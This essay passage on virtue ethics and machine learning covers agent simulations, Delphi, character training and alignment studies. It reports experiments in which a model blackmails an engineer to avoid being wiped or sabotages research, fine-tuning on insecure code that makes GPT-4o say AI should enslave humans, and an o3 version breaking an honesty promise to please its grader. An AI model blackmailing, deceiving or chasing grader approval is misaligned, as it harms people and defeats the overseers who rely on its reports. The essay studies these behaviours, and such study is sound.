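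- The praise-and-blame reward depends on the reactions of other agents, who praise honesty, rescues and sharing and blame their opposites.
- The third reward mixes selfish and selfless aims.

When an agent died, a new one replaced it, usually with virtues averaged from two randomly chosen parents. In some experiments, agents could also copy a moral exemplar. The program paired each agent with another at random, and if both had the same kind of reward but the other had accumulated more of it, the first agent copied all three of the other's virtues.

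Stenseke ran each version ten times for 1,000 days. The mean death rates were:

| Reward | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | not tried |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless mixed | 1.84 | 1.80 |

The mixed reward cut the death rate by a quarter compared with no learning, and the selfish reward raised it by about as much. Praise and blame helped surprisingly little. Their advantage over no learning was less than half the standard deviation (0.51) of the ten runs without learning. Stenseke explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and sharing that left the giver without food. Agents that didn't learn were partly protected from this, because the most self-sacrificing ones tended to die before they could pass on their virtues. By the end of one experiment without learning, average courage had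 fallen to −0.45.

All three groups of learners used the same learning procedure and differed only in their reward, so the "virtues" the agents developed depended on the reward Stenseke chose. BridgeWorld gave the agents no way to judge whether that reward was worth having. In the selfish group, the "moral exemplars" were the agents that had gained most from leaving others to drown, and copying them raised the death rate by a third. Stenseke himself says these agents became virtuous only in the sense of getting better at selfishness.

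Critics might also say that this is consequentialism in disguise, since results determine the rewards. Stenseke replies that outcomes only guide the learning, while the agent's character produces its actions. An agent on the bridge compares its courage with the current and acts, whereas the robot in Gips's consequentialist scheme would add up lives. This is a real difference in how the agent decides, but a consequentialist could accept it, since many consequentialists think people do more good by acquiring reliable habits than by calculating. Stenseke also judges his agents by how many die, which he admits is a crude utilitarian measure that may overlook equality, freedom and justice. He doesn't claim that virtue ethics is superior to the other two theories, and he thinks the most attractive machine would combine all three.

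BridgeWorld shows that a simple reward can shape simple traits, but it is a weak test of Gips's idea. An agent's entire character consists of three numbers, so there is hardly any network. Each dilemma also involves only one virtue, so honesty and kindness can never conflict as they do over Anna's letter. Stenseke acknowledges that he left such conflicts out.

Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues at the University of Agder in Norway wanted a richer setting. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposed training agents in role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*, in which the player is an immigration officer in a fictional country. The officer earns a salary for checking documents correctly and needs it to feed a family, but can also take bribes or bend the rules out of compassion. After about 30 entrants, a spy asks to come in and help overthrow the corrupt government. This kind of game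 is attractive because the moral problem emerges gradually from routine work, without a prompt identifying it as a dilemma.

Vishwanath and colleagues also wanted to keep the virtue out of the reward. Their method, affinity-based reinforcement learning, leaves the game's reward alone and changes the overall quantity that training maximises, so that the agent tends towards a certain style of behaviour. The officer could then earn a salary and still lean towards fairness. This might prevent some of the trouble with rewards, but somebody still has to choose which style of behaviour to encourage.

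### Learning from a good example

Another way to avoid writing down a reward is to let the machine learn from somebody good. Gips had imagined a knowledge engineer following Mother Teresa around. In 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues worked out part of a similar idea in formal logic, in work they called "embryonic". In their model, as Stenseke describes it, one agent admires another when the other's action has a result the first agent wanted. If this happens repeatedly, the first agent takes the second as an exemplar and generalises from its actions.

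Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, suggested using inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method that estimates from someone's behaviour what reward that person most probably pursues. A machine could watch an exemplar, infer the exemplar's reward and then train itself on that reward. Nobody would have to define goodness explicitly, which matters because a machine trained on a bad definition may score highly in ways its designers never wanted.

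The method needs many examples of good behaviour to learn from. Berberich and Diepold consider the lives of saints, the Bible, reports about Muhammad and the biographies of Plutarch, and they suggest that each culture could choose its own exemplars democratically. But these records are probably too few, and they describe situations unlike those of today. So they propose a "modern Plutarch", a record of how large numbers of ordinary people act in a standard set of situations. These people would probably behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded, though they would not be saints.

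This last advantage could cause trouble. If people behave well partly because someone is watching, a method that infers motives from behaviour might identify their motive as wanting to be seen doing good, and the machine would then learn that motive.

Berberich and Diepold argue that a machine with temperance would not want to improve itself without limit or rewrite its own character, since temperance would be part of that character. A courageous machine would let people switch it off if there was a good reason, though perhaps not if a child asked on a whim. Both arguments assume that the machine already has the virtue. Reinforcement learning makes a system seek more reward, and the method doesn't include a point at which the system has enough. They suggest keeping the machine uncertain about its reward so that it has less reason to exploit a flaw in it, but the designers would have to build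 in this safeguard.

Crook and Corneli (2021), in *The Anatomy of moral agency*, illustrate the need for exemplars with a story about robots on a building site, which they represent as a 9-by-9 grid. A novice robot earns a reward for picking up supplies and delivering them. Then a second robot arrives with its own deliveries. While trying new actions, the novice discovers it can bump into the other robot, disable it and deliver the stolen supplies, which is quicker than waiting for more to appear. Each success makes another "mugging" more likely, until it becomes a habit. Nobody wanted this, but the reward depended only on deliveries, not on how the robot got the supplies.

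A mentor robot, perhaps controlled by a human, then behaves kindly towards the second robot while the novice watches. Over time, the novice is supposed to replace its bad habit with kindness. Crook and Corneli compare this to a disciple learning from a rabbi. Their design for the novice draws on the Christian philosopher Dallas Willard, who divided the self into the will, thought, feeling, the body, social relationships and the soul, which holds the others together. They link most of these to regions of the brain. They represent the soul's integrating role as a set of weightings that determine how much each component influences the robot's attention. These weightings change slowly with experience.

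The story illustrates a high-level design, so it is not evidence that a robot would learn kindness this way. Seeing the mentor help a disabled robot doesn't change the novice's reward for a delivery stolen by mugging, so the mentor's example has to influence the novice enough to outweigh that reward.

The philosopher William Bauer objected in 2020 that a machine that learns by imitation will only be as virtuous as the exemplars it imitates, and may miss widely accepted principles that they neglect. If every exemplar in the training data treats women worse than men, the machine would do the same, whereas one that had a principle of equal treatment might detect the problem.

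Stenseke doubts that a learner can never surpass its model. A student may have better judgement or more willpower than the teacher, and people can learn from bad characters how not to behave. But people can do this because they have some other standard by which to judge the teacher. A machine that only imitates has no such standard, so Bauer's objection still applies to it. Stenseke's own agents did have one, since they used their reward to decide whom to copy, but when the reward was selfish, they copied the worst models available.

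He also points out that choosing exemplars is difficult because people disagree about who is virtuous, and because it is circular to define virtues as the traits of exemplars and exemplars as the people who have the virtues. He proposes defining virtues by the goals they serve, but that requires specifying a goal, which imitation was supposed to avoid.

Graff (2024) argues in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* that even a good exemplar may not be enough. Humans can draw the right lesson from a moral example because they share what he calls a "form of life". Suppose a robot watches someone give up a bus seat to an elderly woman. A child can usually tell that what matters is her difficulty in standing rather than the colour of her coat, but a machine without that shared background might generalise from the wrong feature. Graff concludes that machines are unlikely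 to become fully competent moral agents, though he thinks they may be feasible in limited areas of public morality, where this kind of sensitivity matters less.

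## Do today's language models learn character from examples?

Delphi, a network from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is much larger than Guarini's classifier and learned from 1.7 million cases rather than 59. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it to predict what people would say about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). A user types in a short description of an action, and Delphi returns a verdict such as "it's rude". Crowdworkers supplied the judgements it learned from, on matters ranging from Christmas music in November to cutting off contact with one's parents.

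Graff worried that a machine would learn the wrong lesson from an example, but Delphi handled many small changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period, and 79.5% for the later GPT-4, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*.

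Delphi scored 86.9% when trained on only a thousandth of the examples, and training on the rest added about six points. So most of its moral knowledge probably came from the ordinary text that the underlying language model had learned from beforehand.

Delphi's mistakes were often strange. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated $15 million a reasonable sum to spend on Christmas presents for one's own children, and rejected the spending only at $15 billion. Delphi also labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. The crowdworkers were mostly educated white Americans. When Jiang and colleagues tested whether Delphi would affirm 38 human rights for 213 kinds of people, it failed in 1.3% of cases, most often for people who were poor or homeless. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the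 failure rate to 0.2%, although the moral question was much the same.

As one remedy, they built a second version that checks Delphi's verdicts against each other and against Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which Gips had thought might be possible to program. It did 3.7% better than the original on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% worse on ordinary ones. Gips had presented rules and training as separate options, but here adding rules to a trained network improved its performance on difficult queries.

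Jiang and colleagues said that Delphi only describes what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model that gives moral judgements cannot avoid reinforcing norms. The reply seems right, since someone who asks whether an action is wrong and reads "it's wrong" has received a moral judgement, whatever the designers intended.

Even a perfect score would show only that Delphi judges well. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warned that matching human judgements may be an inadequate test of it. Delphi never had to keep a promise or tell anyone an unwelcome truth, but today's assistants have to act, since they answer people's questions and carry out tasks for them.

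### How a language model learns to behave

Developers shape the conduct of an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude in roughly three steps. First, they train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of human writing, adjusting billions of weights to reduce its errors. The resulting network can continue a liar's speech as fluently as a saint's, so it has learned a great deal about character but has no settled character of its own. Next, the developers train it on sample answers that show how an assistant should respond. Finally, the model writes its own answers, people or other AI models grade them, and further training makes highly graded answers more likely.

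Gips's word "non-symbolic" describes every step of a language model's computation, because the model's knowledge is in weights that nobody wrote by hand. But the model reads and writes words, which are symbols, and it can state a moral principle as easily as it can follow one.

Gips's other comparison, that virtue ethics and neural networks both rely on training rather than theory, fits some steps in building a language model better than others. Learning to predict text is certainly training, but the text includes moral philosophy, sermons and legal arguments, so the model absorbs theory too. Training on sample answers resembles learning from the conduct of a moral exemplar, and training by reward comes closest to learning by doing. However, when an AI model grades the answers, it often follows written principles, which reintroduces theory. These similarities are not evidence that Gips influenced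 the people who developed the training methods.

### Putting a character into words

Character training teaches a language model to show stable traits, such as honesty or care, across many situations. The large AI companies do it but disclose few details, so Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published a version that anyone can inspect in *Open Character Training* (2025). They gave three small models 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic and malicious ones.

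For each character they wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease gently. A stronger model read the constitution and answered a set of prompts in character. The model they were training answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution, and training then pushed it towards the stronger model's answers and away from its own. This is fairly close to Aristotle's account of a child's upbringing, in which the teacher has principles and the learner sees only the teacher's conduct.

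In the next stage, which departs from Gips, the model wrote 10,000 descriptions of its own character, some in the form of an encyclopedia biography, and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on this writing. To test how firmly the character held, they had the original model begin a conversation in its usual manner and the trained model continue it. A separate program tried to identify the character from the continuation. The program scored 0.95 out of 1 for Meta's Llama model, compared with 0.79 for a version that had only copied the stronger model. The character also became more stable in the other two models.

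The training also weakened traits that the constitutions did not mention, such as arrogance in the loving character. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned the general character behind a constitution as well as the traits it lists. But much of what they measured was manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring model and the sarcastic one both steered the user away from them, in very different tones. Like the courage unit, the models took on whatever character their teacher chose, and the same method also produced the malicious character, a saboteur that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

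Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe guiding a model either by clear rules or by good values and judgement that it can apply in context. They generally prefer the second approach. They want Claude to have "practical wisdom", and to understand its situation well enough to work out for itself any rule they might have written. They also keep a few firm rules, called hard constraints, and try to explain the reasons for them.

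They also argue that training a narrow habit can teach a model a broad, unwanted trait. If Claude learned to always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional topic, even when this didn't help the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person.

### Do reasons help?

Gips read Aristotle as putting practice before theory, so he might have expected examples of good behaviour to work better than explanations of it. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested something close to this. They put Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by doing something wrong. In one, an AI agent learns from a company's emails that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the agent. The agent can blackmail him. In the others,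 it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Models that chose blackmail often wrote in their reasoning that the act could count as blackmail, and then did it anyway. They would probably have passed a test like Delphi's.

The researchers then trained the model further on different sets of examples and measured how often it still did wrong:

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Wrongdoing |
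|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| An AI resists and explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who has a moral dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

A token is a word or piece of a word. The good examples in the second row had a surprisingly small effect, given how closely their situations resembled the test. After training on the right action thousands of times, the model still went wrong about two-thirds as often as before. Adding the reasons had a much larger effect.

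The last row fits Gips's proposal least well. In those examples the AI talks a person through a difficult choice, as it might if someone asked whether to break the promise to Anna, but faces no temptation itself. Habituation is supposed to work through practice, yet here a model behaved better after learning to give good advice than after practising good behaviour. It also did best on a broader test of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct its developers don't intend. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of wrongdoing was 19%.

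The experiment did not fully separate the effect of reasons from the effect of actions. To get answers that explained the values behind them, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, the most effective of which told it to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. The answers may therefore have differed in more than their explanations. The model also learned the reasons the same way it learned everything else, by adjusting its weights to fit examples. The experiment is good evidence against training on conduct alone, but it does not show that theory can replace training.

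Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. With a large collection of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of the documents lasted through later training with rewards. But the models sometimes gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. Similarly, Burnyeat's learner can know that people call an action noble before learning to love it.

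### A bad habit that spread

Training on bad examples can change a model's character far more than intended. Betley et al. (2025) reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account.

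Researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't warn about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, compared with 0% before the training. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a bored user try expired medicines. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

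The same code had no such effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for an innocent purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, as well as their content. In the harmful version, the assistant tricks someone who trusts it. The two sets of examples contain the same code and differ only in the motive they imply, which supports the idea that the model picks up a character from its examples.

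Later research gives a plausible explanation. Several teams found patterns of activity inside the networks that correspond to character traits, and some teams could raise or lower misalignment by adding or subtracting such a pattern. One team found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active in unrelated conversations. The network had presumably learned from human writing that people who cheat in one way often behave badly in others, so becoming more like such a person was the quickest way to fit the new examples. The vices in these models appeared together, much as Aristotle believed the full virtues do because they all depend on practical wisdom.

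More reassuringly, one team found that the wider misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that further training on a small number of harmless examples greatly reduced it. A model can therefore recover from bad habits, at least of this kind, much faster than most people do.

### Honest while somebody is marking

A careful developer could remove bad examples such as insecure code. Reward causes a subtler problem, because a model can get it by behaving well for the wrong reason. In BridgeWorld, the choice of reward determined which "virtues" the agents developed, but those agents had no concept of a grader. A language model can have information about its grader and may learn to aim directly at the grader's approval.

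This is hard to detect because a model that aims to be honest and one that aims for high marks will give the same answers as long as the grader rewards honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents. They taught one copy that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and taught the other the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

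The researchers did this with an early and a late version from the training of o3, an OpenAI model. The training aimed at improving its abilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but far less honest when it believed the opposite. Anyone who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that training had improved its character. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on.

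Aristotle distinguished doing a just act from doing it as a just person does, for its own sake, and that distinction describes this result well. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought the grader wanted it to, but the promise itself seems to have had little influence. Choosing an act for its own sake may involve more than any experiment can measure, but Højmark and colleagues have found a practical test for one way of failing to do so.

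The result suggests that using reward to make a model capable can, as a side effect, teach it to care about approval. It does not show that the public version of o3 behaved this way, because the versions studied lacked safety training. Kutasov and colleagues say their own methods would not prevent a model from learning to exploit its rewards if its training encouraged this.

### Is virtue the right aim?

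A commentary on the law and security site Lawfare calls Claude's constitution "Aristotelian to its core" and equates the judgement Claude is meant to use with Aristotle's practical wisdom. It notes that Amanda Askell, who led the work on the constitution, has a doctorate in moral philosophy. The Aristotelian label fits the document's general approach, but it fits the hard constraints less well, because they work like the rules of a deontological theory.

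Askell and colleagues give arguments for both good character and rules. Their main argument for character is that no list of rules can anticipate every situation, and following a rule where it no longer serves its purpose can do harm, while someone with good judgement can adapt. They also see advantages in rules, because people can see in advance what a rule requires and can easily tell when a model has broken it. Rules also make a model harder to talk into bad behaviour, and they don't depend on its good sense. Askell and colleagues therefore favour rules where mistakes would be very serious or where there is reason to doubt the model's judgement.

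That doubt also explains the most un-Aristotelian part of the document. When safety and ethics conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, even if it is confident in its own reasoning. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Askell and colleagues explain that imperfect training may have given Claude harmful values without anyone noticing, including Claude. They argue that a good person in Claude's position would accept such a check for now.

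A follower of Aristotle could object that practical wisdom includes knowing when to make an exception, and that a model forbidden to act on that knowledge is kept at the level of a nice teenager. But parents have good reason to supervise a teenager whose judgement they cannot yet assess, and the o3 experiment shows how difficult it is to assess a model's character from its good behaviour. The experiment also exposes a weakness in the safeguard, because developers have to train models to accept oversight too, and a model that cared only about its marks would readily accept oversight as long as it believed it was being marked.
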